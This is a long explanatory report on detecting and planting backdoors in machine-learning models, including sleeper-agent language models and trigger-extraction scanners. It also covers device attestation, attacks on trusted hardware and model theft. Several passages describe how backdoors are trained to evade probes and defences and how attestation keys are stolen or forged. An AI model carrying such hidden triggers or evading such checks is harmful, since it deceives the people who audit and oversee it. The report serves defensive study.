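A new input's score is d·h, which is high if its activations resemble group A's. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues used such probes in 2024 to identify triggered behaviour in a sleeper agent with an AUC above 0.99. They built the probes from examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

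A probe flags a backdoor when the trigger appears, so it can be used to monitor a model in use. It doesn't help an auditor if the trigger never appears during the audit. Its accuracy may also depend on how the attacker trained the backdoor. The TrojAI testers built their probes with known triggers, which auditors don't have. The average best AUC was 0.998 when training had placed the attacker's response straight after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that an attacker who knows the probe could train the backdoor to avoid it.

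Recognising the trigger inside a model isn't enough to show how to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Certain internal features separated prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly, but disabling a feature that detected the trigger did not always stop the model from changing language. Other features, further along the path from trigger to answer, did control the language change. The TrojAI testers used a similar technique on a model whose trigger was the word "playfully" and could not isolate any feature for it.

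Training that disturbs a model's activations directly has removed some backdoors more successfully than training that searches for bad prompts, even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether the repair worked.

### Triggers that a language model gives away

A backdoored language model may reveal its trigger, because such models memorise parts of their training text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that uses this. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation and collects the output. Backdoored models tend to reproduce their poisoned examples more readily than their clean ones. The accompanying paper, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), reports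 that the output often includes a complete poisoned example with its trigger.

The scanner picks out suspicious pieces of this text and tries them in ordinary prompts. A real trigger has two visible effects. The model's attention, the mechanism that decides which words influence the next one, concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The answer also becomes much more predictable. Entropy measures this:

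H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible next word. Four equally likely words give 2 bits. If a trigger raises one of them to 97% and leaves the others at 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.24 bits. The scanner combines such signs into a ranked list of possible triggers.

Microsoft tested a scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The scanner works best if the trigger always produces the same response. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models.

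*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) casts some doubt on whether models leak poisoned training data so easily. The researchers planted a backdoor triggered by prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter, then had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. This kind of trigger is harder to recover than a fixed phrase because there is no single string for the model to memorise, and the experiment didn't use Microsoft's formatting markers. Still, the result suggests that the scanner could miss triggers based on meaning. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tests methods for reconstructing such triggers, including a prompt implying that the year is 2028, from a model's internal signals. The methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

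Microsoft also found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, which makes the trigger easier to find. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words could set off the same harmful behaviour. But the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned behaved normally when they saw phrases similar to the trigger. An attacker can include such phrases in the training data, paired with harmless answers.

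The attention pattern helps only once the auditor has a candidate trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that clean and backdoored models spread their attention about equally widely on ordinary text.

### A backdoor along a direction the model already uses

Attackers can design backdoors with these inspections in mind. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, May 2026) demonstrates a backdoor in image classifiers that exaggerates a feature the model learned in normal training. A network that can distinguish two types of blood cell must have some internal direction, v, along which the activations for the two types differ. The attacker finds v with a simple linear classifier and keeps only its largest entries.

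During training, the network has one extra layer just before its output. The attacker then stretches that layer's weights along v. If the weights originally varied equally in all directions, with variance σ², the change would be

σ²I → σ²I + θvvᵀ

The variance becomes σ² + θ along v and stays at σ² in every direction perpendicular to v. The attacker then multiplies the extra layer into the output layer, so the finished file has the usual structure. Afterwards, the attacker computes the trigger, a faint pattern that pushes a picture's activations along v until the model misclassifies one class as the other.

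Eggen and colleagues tested 16 pairs of classes, 12 of them in medical images, with two standard types of network. The trigger worked 85% to 100% of the time. It also worked on models without the backdoor, sometimes almost as often, so its success rate overstates the backdoor's effect.

They then tried to remove the backdoor by pruning weights, retraining for five rounds, doing both, adding random noise to the weights, and clipping, which caps the size of the largest weights. They generally stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by 5%. They also ran Neural Cleanse and a newer program for reconstructing triggers. Neural Cleanse missed all 16 backdoors, probably because each made the model mistake only one class for one other.

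| Network and planned mistake | Trigger on clean model | Trigger on backdoored model | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, basophil as eosinophil | 19% | 96% | 73% |
| ResNet18, erythroblast as basophil | 49% | 90% | 54% |
| ResNet18, lymphocytes as debris | 27% | 88% | 35% |
| Vision Transformer, fat tissue as background | 96% | 100% | 100% |

In the second and third cases in the table, clipping brought the trigger's success close to its level on a clean model and lowered accuracy by one to three points. Eggen and colleagues' conclusion that no defence neutralised the attack without making the model unusable therefore seems too strong for these two cases. But a defender who didn't know the trigger could not tell them from the first case, where the attack still worked 73% of the time. Pruning made the trigger more effective in some models.

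The backdoor sometimes reduced accuracy on clean inputs. In one tissue classifier, accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, although most losses were much smaller.

Eggen and colleagues concede that they have not proved the backdoor undetectable. The 2022 proof for simple networks relied on a random secret direction and weights drawn from a known distribution. In their attack, an inspector can estimate the direction from the model, and nobody has a mathematical description of the weights that ordinary training produces. They conjecture that no practical test would work for suitable settings, but cannot say how small θ must be. They also assume that the inspector has no clean model and cannot train one. Their results are good evidence that the defences they tried fail, but much weaker evidence that a test designed for this attack would fail.

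### Why most flags would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose an online library holds 100,000 models, of which 100 have backdoors, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It flags 95 backdoored models and 4,995 clean ones, so the share of flags that are real is

95 ÷ (95 + 4,995) = 95 ÷ 5,090 = 1.9%

A flag raises the chance of a backdoor from 0.1% to 1.9%, which is a big increase but not proof. A pass lowers the chance to about one in 19,000, since only five of the 94,910 models that pass have a backdoor.

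Nobody knows how many published models have backdoors, so the figure of 100 is an assumption. If half of the models came from one dishonest supplier, nearly every flag would be correct.

In the original example, for half of the flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 1,050. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is this low, a tester would have to run it on roughly 3,150 clean models without a false alarm. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 20%.

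A second test helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 90 real flags and 250 false ones, so 27% would be real. But a natural shortcut can cause several detectors to make the same mistake. An auditor should therefore choose tests that work in different ways, such as one that reconstructs triggers and one that analyses weights.

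If a test flags a model, the auditor should keep it out of any important use while looking for evidence that somebody else can check. The most useful evidence is a candidate trigger, which the auditor can add to fresh examples to see whether it reliably changes the model's answer, and then try on other models trained for the same task. If it changes the answers of all the models, it is probably a natural weakness or an ordinary adversarial example. If it works only on the flagged model, the case for tampering is much stronger, though a quirk of training could still explain the result. Records of who trained the model and on what data may settle the matter, as may comparing the model's hash with that of an approved copy.

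If a test flags a model but nobody finds a working trigger, the owner has to weigh the harm a hidden behaviour could do against the trouble of replacing the model. The owner of a toy might reasonably keep using it. For a heart monitor, replacing the model with one from a trusted source is safer than trying to clean it. The finding can be worth acting on even if nobody tampered with the model. Wang and colleagues point out that the names their program flagged that nobody had tampered with were easier to imitate than the others.

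### Inspecting a model inside a small device

Searching for triggers takes far more computing than running the model. Searching the face model took 5.2 hours on a powerful graphics card, and Wang and colleagues estimated up to 17 days for larger models. A doorbell camera can't run such a search, so the auditor has to get the model out of the device first. The file may be encrypted or, as on the Wyze cameras, may run only on an accelerator chip that ordinary computers can't emulate.

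An auditor who can only watch the device in use has even less information. The Wyze detector reports labels without scores, so an auditor searching for triggers can't tell whether a small change to the picture helped. The auditor could still try many patches and count missed detections, but would learn much less from each attempt.

The auditor also has to test the copy from the device, not just the maker's original, because rounding the weights can switch on a backdoor. Neural Cleanse can't work directly on rounded weights, so the auditor first has to convert them back to approximate real values, which worked for Google's nudity filter. The auditor then has to confirm that any trigger found this way works on the device.

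Weight analysis did best on small models, which is one advantage of small size. It requires a collection of similar models known to be clean or backdoored. A camera maker could train such a collection for its own detector, at some expense, but an outsider with a single camera would have no models to compare with the one inside it.

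## Checking that a device runs the approved software and model

A camera's maker has a trustworthy copy of the model that the camera is supposed to run, which an outside auditor usually lacks. It is still hard to check a customer's camera against that copy, because altered firmware can report the approved hash. To address this, engineers start from a small piece of hardware that an intruder cannot change and check each program before it runs.

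### Secure boot

When a camera with secure boot gets power, its processor runs a short program that the chipmaker built permanently into the chip. This program reads the next one, the bootloader, from a separate memory chip and checks the maker's signature on it. The public key for this check, or a hash of the key, is stored in fuses, tiny links in the processor chip that nobody can restore once the factory has burned them. The bootloader then checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the camera's main program and its detector. If any signature is wrong, the start-up stops.

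An attacker can still open the camera and rewrite its memory chip, but the camera will not run the altered code unless the attacker also has the maker's signing key. But secure boot does not protect against flaws in the signed code, such as the one Dixken used to take over a 3D printer.

It also gives outsiders no evidence. A camera that skipped every check looks the same from the street as one that passed them.

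### Measured boot and remote attestation

Measured boot creates a record of what the device loaded. Before each program starts, the previous one computes its hash, called a measurement, and combines it with the contents of a register in protected hardware:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Software can add measurements to the register but cannot set it to an arbitrary value. Only a restart resets it to zero.

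Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so take a toy version that keeps the last two digits of 7 × old value + 3 × measurement. Suppose the bootloader's measurement is 52 and the detector's is 18:

after the bootloader: (7 × 0) + (3 × 52) = 156, so the register holds 56

after the detector: (7 × 56) + (3 × 18) = 446, so the register holds 46

Now suppose somebody alters the bootloader, and its measurement becomes 53. The register holds 59 after the first step and 67 after the second. The final value is different even though the detector hasn't changed.

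The altered bootloader cannot remove its own measurement, because the chip's built-in program recorded it before the bootloader ran. But it could record a false measurement of the detector. In the toy version, recording 11 instead of 18 brings the register back to 46. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a false measurement that brings the register back to its earlier value.

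In remote attestation, an outside server, perhaps the maker's, asks for the register's value and sends a new random number with each request. The protected hardware signs the number and the value together, using a secret key that the camera's ordinary software cannot read. Because the number changes, an intruder cannot reuse a report from before the break-in. The camera also sends its list of measurements, so the server can recompute the register's value and see which file differs.

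Oesch and colleagues think that on small devices, attestation is most useful for controlling access to the model. The maker's server sends the model, or the key to decrypt it, only after the device has shown that it is in an approved state.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version for servers, lists the assumptions that anyone who accepts such a report still has to make. The chipmaker must have put no backdoor in the chip, kept its root keys safe and written firmware without exploitable flaws. The cryptography must be sound, and whoever houses the machine must not attack it physically. Researchers have shown on real hardware that the assumptions about firmware and physical access can fail.

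### Whether the checks reach the model

A chain of checks that ends with the operating system does not cover the model. The Wyze cameras download their detector separately, so the program that loads it would have to check its signature every time. Phones check an app's signature, which covers a model packed inside the app, but an app that downloads its model later has to check that model itself.

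Signing a model is not difficult. The maker hashes its files and signs the list of hashes, and the Open Source Security Foundation has published a specification for doing this. Phone researchers have mostly pursued other goals. Huang and colleagues sort the existing defences into four groups: disguising the model, restricting who may run it, running it in protected hardware and marking it so that its owner can prove theft. None of these is primarily a check that the file is unaltered. This is better evidence of researchers' priorities than of how products work, since makers rarely publish how they check a model.

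Checking the model file alone would not be enough. HiddenLayer's researchers suppressed detections on a Wyze camera by editing its settings files, which would have left the model's hash unchanged. Oesch and colleagues recommend a signed manifest for each device that also covers the preprocessing, the runtime, the accelerator's configuration and the versions allowed. Settings that owners may change are awkward to include because they have no single approved value, but a maker could at least sign the list of labels and set limits on the thresholds.

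### Stolen keys and old versions

A thief with the maker's signing key can produce altered firmware that passes every signature check. In 2023, criminals who had broken into the Taiwanese computer maker MSI published some of its private keys, including keys for Intel's version of secure boot. A maker can replace a stolen key if its devices can accept a new one, but not if the factory burned the old key's hash into the chip.

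An attacker without the key may be able to reinstall an old version with a known flaw, as STAR Labs did with the Brother printer. To prevent this, the device needs to keep a record of the newest version it has accepted where an intruder cannot turn it back. Some computers use flash-chip counters that can only go up. *Hello Again* (2026) describes attacks on these counters aimed at guessing the PINs that unlock Windows laptops. The researchers built a circuit board that sits between the flash chip and the mainboard of a Framework laptop. Chips from one manufacturer, Winbond, leaked the secret key that protects the counter. A flaw in how AMD's system used the counters left it open to attack even when the chip itself was secure.

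AMD's server processors use a more elegant method, which ties the attestation key to the firmware version. Each processor contains a secret number, the root seed. For firmware with version number v, the chip computes

seed for version v = the root seed, hashed 255 − v times

Firmware version 9 gets a seed that the chip has hashed 246 times, and version 10 gets one hashed 245 times. Hashing version 10's seed once more gives version 9's, but nobody can reverse a hash. An attacker who breaks into old firmware therefore cannot sign a report as if it came from newer firmware.

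The method fails if an attacker gets the root seed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from an AMD EPYC Milan processor using software alone. They exploited a decryption flaw, which AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details, to run their own code on the small security processor inside the chip. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the most sensitive fuses but had not properly blocked writes. One method burns a new public key into the chip, which then accepts the attacker's firmware with a higher version number. The other recovers the seed bit by bit from side effects.

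With the seed, Shen and Qin could forge a valid report for any firmware version. A customer checking the report would see an up-to-date machine, whatever it was running. The attacker needs full control of the server's main software and the ability to rewrite its firmware chip, both of which a dishonest hosting company would have. Milan is the first generation with this design, and the attack does not show that later generations have the same weakness.

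### After the check

Even an accurate start-up check shows only the camera's state at start-up. Oesch and colleagues call a measurement a snapshot, which cannot prove that a later answer came from the approved model. The Rowhammer attacks and Eclypsium's demonstration changed the weights after start-up.

The main processor usually hashes a model's weights and then sends them to the graphics processor (GPU), which gives an attacker time to alter them on the way. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, October 2025) proposes that the GPU compute the hash instead, so that the device checks the weights where it uses them.

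An ordinary hash processes a file from beginning to end, which would leave most of a GPU's thousands of parallel units idle. Spoczynski and Melara therefore use a Merkle tree. The GPU splits the model into blocks, hashes many of them at once, and then hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains. A tree over a million blocks has about 20 levels, so if the maker updates one block, the GPU has to recompute only that block's hash and about 20 others.

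The two Intel researchers state that this cuts the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but they give no measurements. Seconds is plausible because the connection they describe carries 32 gigabytes a second, so moving the model to the GPU takes about three seconds. The "minutes" figure is less certain, since they also estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which is 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes.

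Their sample code also leaves a gap of the kind they want to close. It reads the model file and hashes it on the GPU, then reads the file from storage again to load the model, so someone who swapped the file between the two reads would get an altered model past the check. This is easy to fix. The larger obstacle is that, on current hardware, an intruder who controls the machine could falsify the result of the check. Signed hardware evidence would prevent this, but it depends on a future Intel feature.

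Checking a 250-kilobyte model on a home camera is fast enough to do often, but the result is reliable only if an intruder can't tamper with the program doing the checking.

### Running the model in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that hardware shields from everything else, including the operating system. If the whole model ran inside one, an intruder with full control of the camera's ordinary software could not change the weights. Small devices usually have too little protected memory for that, so most designs put only some of the model's layers inside and leave the rest exposed, according to Oesch and colleagues.

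They also describe Slalom, a 2019 design by Tramèr and Boneh that leaves the heavy arithmetic to an unprotected accelerator and checks the answers. The check relies on an old shortcut for multiplication. Suppose a layer has two outputs, with weights (2, 1) and (3, 4), and the input is (5, 2). The correct outputs are 12 and 23. The protected part picks two secret random numbers, say 1 and 3, and uses them in advance to combine the approved weights:

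1 × (2, 1) + 3 × (3, 4) = (11, 13)

It then compares two sums:

(11 × 5) + (13 × 2) = 81

(1 × 12) + (3 × 23) = 81

The two sums agree, so the outputs are almost certainly right. If someone flips a bit in the accelerator's memory, changing the weight 3 to 1, the second output becomes 13 and the second sum becomes 51, which exposes the change. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the check needs about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million.

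Slalom protects against tampering in memory better than another hash would, because it checks the calculation itself. It does not protect the steps before and after the calculation, so an intruder could still alter the picture on its way in or drop the alert on its way out. The accelerator also has access to the weights, so Slalom does not keep the model secret.

### Attacks with a soldering iron

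Trusted execution environments in servers encrypt the data they keep in memory. In 2025, researchers published two attacks that get around this encryption with a device called an interposer, which fits between a memory module and its socket.

The first, Battering RAM, uses a module that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the work took place. The module passes everything through unchanged until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to memory the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this lets the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay an earlier version of it, and that the attack affects Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory.

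The other attack, TEE.fail, works on the newer DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *Poster* (2026) that they built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

Both attacks exploit a shortcut in the encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted block under the same key. Someone watching the memory cannot read a block but can recognise it when it reappears.

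That was enough to steal an attestation key. To sign a report, the processor picks a secret number k for that one signature and works through it a few bits at a time, looking up each piece in a table. Chuang and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of every table entry, then watched which entries came up. If the pieces are four bits long, for example, the table has 16 entries and each lookup reveals four bits of k. Once k is known, the long-term key d follows from the published signature:

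d = (s × k − z) ÷ r

Here r and s are the two halves of the signature, z is a number computed from the signed message, and the division is a special kind that uses only whole numbers.

The key came from an Intel machine whose attestation status was up to date. The researchers could use it to sign any report they liked. They also used a report from a different computer to pass Nvidia's attestation check while running programs with no protection.

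Intel has indicated that it cannot repair the encryption in existing processors with an update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also reports that a fix needs new hardware, and notes that Intel's older design for consumer computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption at every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped this to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no countermeasure because it considers physical attacks out of scope.

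That position is reasonable for a server in a guarded building, where an outsider would have trouble fitting an interposer. It offers little reassurance to a customer who distrusts the company running the building. Some services now check where a machine is, or accept only specific processors that someone has confirmed are in a safe place.

Nobody has shown these two attacks on a home camera or a phone, which use different protected hardware, but those designs have failed too. Oesch and colleagues cite CLKSCREW, an older attack that broke Arm's TrustZone, the protected area in many phones, by misusing the processor's power controls to cause errors. CLKSCREW targeted one particular implementation, but a camera on an outside wall is much easier to reach than a server, so its maker should not assume that protected hardware will stop a determined attacker.

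### A second processor for a dollar or two

Many cheap devices have no protected hardware. *A Zero-Trust Multi-Processor Reporter-Verifier Design of Edge Devices for Firmware Authenticity* (Maiti and Kist, 2025) proposes adding a second small processor to check the first. The main processor, called the reporter, runs the sensors and sends out the data. The second, called the verifier, regularly reads the reporter's firmware through the connection factories use to program such chips, and compares the firmware's hashes with the approved ones.

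A small verifier cannot hold the whole firmware at once, so it works in blocks. If the reporter has 256 kilobytes of storage and the verifier has 8 kilobytes of working memory, the verifier would need 256 ÷ 8 = 32 blocks. The verifier can compare the hashes itself or send them to a blockchain, a shared record that no single company can secretly rewrite.

Maiti and Kist tested the idea on Arduino boards, simple circuit boards popular with hobbyists, using ten sample programs. A check took between 7.5 and 13.5 seconds and drew an extra 2 to 5 milliamperes. At the upper end, hourly checks would use about 0.8 watt-hours a year, less than an AA battery holds. Signing the result took another 6.2 seconds. Maiti and Kist estimate that the extra processor should add no more than $1 or $2 to a device's cost.

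The design's main strength is that it does not rely on altered firmware to report its own hash. Each check restarts the reporter, though, so the reporter has a wire that lets it postpone a check while it is busy. Altered firmware could use this to postpone checks indefinitely, and somebody would have to treat the missing confirmations as an alarm. The programming connection can write firmware as well as read it, so a compromised verifier could install the attacker's version. The verifier also reads only stored firmware and would miss code that exists only in working memory. Maiti and Kist did not test a camera, which has far more software than these sample programs.

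A failed check also has to lead to some action. A camera can refuse to start and tell its owner why, but Oesch and colleagues warn that shutting down a heart monitor may do as much harm as the attack. They also warn that an attacker who learns how to make the check fail can use it to switch devices off.

### Authentic and harmless

These checks all show that a model is the one its maker released, but not that it is free of backdoors. If the maker has unknowingly signed a detector that ignores anyone wearing a certain sticker, secure boot still accepts the file, the attestation report is genuine, and a second processor's hourly hash checks pass.

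Secure boot can even make the problem harder to fix for an owner who discovers it, because the camera will not run a clean replacement that the maker has not signed.

Spoczynski and Melara want the supplier of the training data, the creator of the original model and the company that adapted it each to sign their own contribution. These signatures would help investigators trace a backdoor to its source, but they would not show that the data was safe, because a company that unknowingly collected poisoned pictures from the web would still sign the data.

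Maiti and Kist designed their scheme with dishonest developers in mind. Everyone who relies on a device's data agrees on the firmware in advance, so the device's owner cannot secretly replace it with a version that reports false temperatures. Calling this protection "perfect", as they do, is too strong, because it depends on someone having read and understood the agreed source code. Even then, a compiler like Thompson's could put a backdoor into the finished program. A machine-learning model cannot be checked by reading it, because its behaviour is in its weights.

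Attestation makes testing more useful. An auditor may spend weeks searching a single model file for triggers. If attestation shows that a million cameras run that exact file, the auditor's result applies to all of them. Without attestation, a clean test of the maker's copy is weak evidence that an installed camera's model has no triggers.

If the maker has already released a backdoor, Oesch and colleagues think the main remaining defence is to test how devices behave. They suggest occasionally sending devices inputs with known answers, but concede that these inputs may never include the backdoor's trigger and that a compromised device may detect the test.

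### Signatures that may weaken with age

Digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that nobody can solve fast enough to forge a signature. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some cryptographic methods now used online, through tests of unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the newer NIST standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods, so the effect on firmware signatures is unknown.

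If the weaknesses did extend to a common signature method, an attacker who rediscovered them might be able to sign firmware without stealing a key. Makers could move websites and apps to a new method fairly quickly, but a camera couldn't switch if its permanent start-up code supports only the old one.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) raised this problem a few days earlier, in advice for operators of the government's most sensitive systems. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the agency warned that firmware signatures and the hardware that supports them may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and told operators to prioritise them. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Keenan Skelly, the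 founder of Divergent Labs, told gHale that organisations will have to replace such equipment, including the badge reader at the front door. The NSA's advice does not bind camera makers, but their products can stay in use for ten years.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network or another device. From 11 September 2026, under the timetable adopted in 2024, makers must report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning about them. This applies to products already on sale. From 11 December 2027, new products must also meet the Act's security requirements.

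Those requirements include protecting programs, data and settings against changes the user has not authorised, and reporting any corruption. Makers must also fix vulnerabilities during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The Act does not specifically require secure boot or attestation, so a maker can choose another method that suits the risk. Home security cameras are on its list of important products, and their makers need an outside assessment unless they follow recognised standards. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

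The Act excludes medical devices covered by the EU's separate medical rules. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new applications for connected medical devices since 29 March 2023. The maker must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, provide updates, and give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of the device's software components. The maker must also show reasonable assurance that the device is secure. Since October 2023, the FDA has been able to refuse applications that lack this information.

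The FDA's guidance comes closer to the methods described here, recommending that devices accept only signed firmware and updates, block a return to old versions and, where feasible, check their code while it is running. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that ignores it has to convince the agency some other way. Neither the EU Act nor the American law requires makers to give owners an approved hash or an attestation report that they could check themselves.

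## Theft and falsified results

Most of the attacks on models described so far were experiments. The crimes on record involve stolen data and rigged games of chance, where somebody altered software in ordinary ways. Researchers routinely steal models and publish the results, but thieves have good reason to keep quiet, so it is harder to tell how often models are stolen outside research.

### Copying a model out of a device

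The easiest way to steal a model is to download the app that contains it and read the file. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Zhichuang Sun and colleagues at Northeastern University examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 41% left the model unprotected. The researchers also ran apps that did protect their models, and extracted the models from 66% of them using simple methods. If that rate held for every protected app, models could be taken from about 80% of the 1,468 apps.

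These figures are at least five years old, and newer ones measure slightly different things, so they don't show whether the 41% has risen or fallen. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state in *THEMIS* that most models in apps are still unprotected, but they rely partly on Sun's count. Their own tool could extract the model, change it and rebuild the app for 327 of 403 Android apps, or 81%. On Apple's systems, Agyemang and colleagues could read learned numbers in about a third of the model files and related items they collected.

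Encrypting the model file gives limited protection, because the app has to decrypt the model before running it. A phone's owner with some skill can start the app and copy the decrypted model from memory. In a trial on several apps, an earlier tool for copying models this way failed on nearly half of the encrypted models, partly because its copies lacked the description of the inputs and outputs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues filled in this missing information by recording what the app exchanged with the model while it ran.

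Very small devices may have no memory protection. Porsia, Ruospo and Sanchez (2024), in *Model theft attack against a tinyML application*, stole a digit-recognition model from a low-power processor design that lets any running code read all of its memory. They had put a buffer overflow into the program themselves, so the test is weak evidence of how easily an attacker would find one. Working out where their own code would land could take about half an hour. The code then sent the entire data memory out through a serial port. The model's format has a standard marker near the start of the file, so they could find the model without knowing its size. Memory protection would have stopped them, but designers of such chips often leave it out to save energy and space.

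Other methods infer the weights from physical signals instead of reading the memory. A chip draws slightly more power, and gives off slightly stronger radio emissions, when it handles numbers with more 1s in binary. Suppose an attacker knows the inputs and wants to find out whether a weight is 5 or 7. When the input changes from 3 to 9, a weight of 5 gives products of 15 and then 45, which both contain four 1s, so the power stays level. A weight of 7 gives 21 and then 63, which contain three and six 1s, so the power rises. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker has to average many of them.

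In 2019, Lejla Batina and colleagues recovered the structure and weights of small networks on two common types of microcontroller from the chips' radio emissions. In 2024, researchers at North Carolina State University worked out the structure of models, but not the weights, on Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices, with 99.91% accuracy. Both groups held a probe close to the chip, so these methods suit someone who has bought the device and can open it.

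### What a stolen copy is good for

A competitor may copy a model to avoid paying to train one, but someone who wants to deceive a device mainly uses the copy to design inputs. The script that fooled Google's nudity filter ran 100 rounds of calculation on a copy. Without a copy, the most direct substitute would be to change each of a picture's 150,528 numbers in turn, querying the phone after each change, and to repeat this for all 100 rounds. That would take about 15 million queries, or 17 days at ten a second. Better search methods need far fewer queries, but the phone shows only whether it has blurred the picture, so the attacker would learn nothing from most small changes.

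A copy of the model also lets an attacker test attacks in private. Someone who plans to get past a camera by carrying a printed picture can try a thousand designs at home and take only the best one to the victim's door.

Attackers don't always need a copy of the exact model they want to fool. Many phone apps use an adapted version of a well-known public model, and inputs designed to fool the public version often fool the adapted one too. An attacker can therefore start by downloading the public model. Huang and colleagues cover this group of attacks in their survey of models in phones.

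### What a watermark can prove

An owner who suspects that a model was stolen can look for a watermark, a secret mark the owner put into the model beforehand. A white-box watermark is a pattern in the model's weights or structure. Checking for it usually requires the suspect model's file, which a thief may have encrypted. A black-box watermark is a backdoor planted by the owner. To check for it, the owner only has to query the suspect model with pictures that contain the backdoor's trigger.

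Suppose a model sorts pictures into ten categories and its watermark works on 80% of pictures with the trigger, about the minimum that the best method in *THEMIS* achieved. The owner submits 20 such pictures, and the model puts 16 of them in the chosen category. If an unrelated model picked that category one time in ten, the chance of it doing so for at least 16 of the 20 pictures would be about one in three trillion. This calculation doesn't hold if the trigger happens to resemble the chosen category, so the owner should also test the trigger on models that are certainly unrelated.

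A result like this is strong evidence that the suspect model was derived from the marked one, but it doesn't show who stole the model or when. It also doesn't help against someone who keeps the copy private and uses it to design deceptive inputs, because the owner has no suspect model to query.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues intend their tool for app stores, which could mark models for developers who lack the expertise. The store would unpack a finished app, rewrite some of the model's weights without any training, and put the app back together. An attacker planting a harmful backdoor would follow much the same steps. The experiment's 327 successes, which included apps that recognise skin cancer and banknotes, are also good evidence that an outsider can alter the models in many published apps. Getting the altered app onto someone else's phone is a separate problem, because it would no longer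 carry the developer's signature.

Watermarks could also make inspection harder. A program that searches for backdoors might flag an honest model because of its owner's mark.

### The number-plate camera

In September 2026, a group calling itself stegan0gram took down a roadside camera that was in use. It was made by Flock Safety, which supplies number-plate readers to American police forces. According to *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026), the hackers stole a nearly complete copy of the camera's stored data and shared it with 404 Media and WIRED, which published their findings on 16 September.

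The stolen Flock camera ran Android, and several parts of its storage were unencrypted. Constantin (2026), in *Why just destroy them*, reports that one unencrypted part held a key to another section, which contained much of the recorded video and many still images. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted. Each clip lasted a second or two, according to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026). Logs covering about 21 days showed that the camera had taken roughly 1.6 million images of 50,200 vehicles. Flock had said that images stayed on a camera only briefly after upload, which is hard to reconcile with what the hackers found.

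The camera detected people as well as vehicles, and it selected and cropped pictures before uploading them. Flock's servers apparently read the plates. The camera's detector sometimes misidentified bumper stickers as plates, and once did the same with an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag. The logs recorded more than 27,000 errors from attempts to save pictures when the storage was full, along with many crashes and restarts. The owner of a device this unreliable would have little reason to suspect tampering after a wrong result or an unexplained restart.

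The hackers had physical possession of the camera and did not break into Flock's network. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they made any camera produce false results. Flock responded that removing its cameras is illegal, that nobody had reported the flaws through its official process, and that it didn't have enough detail to assess the claims.

The theft may still have made falsification easier. SimeonOnSecurity's self-published analysis, *50+ Critical Security Vulnerabilities Expose Nation’s Largest Private Surveillance Network*, reports that the camera stored credentials for Flock's servers in plain text. If the servers still accept those credentials, a thief might be able to pose as the camera and send fake pictures without tampering with a model.

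### Lottery numbers that one man could predict

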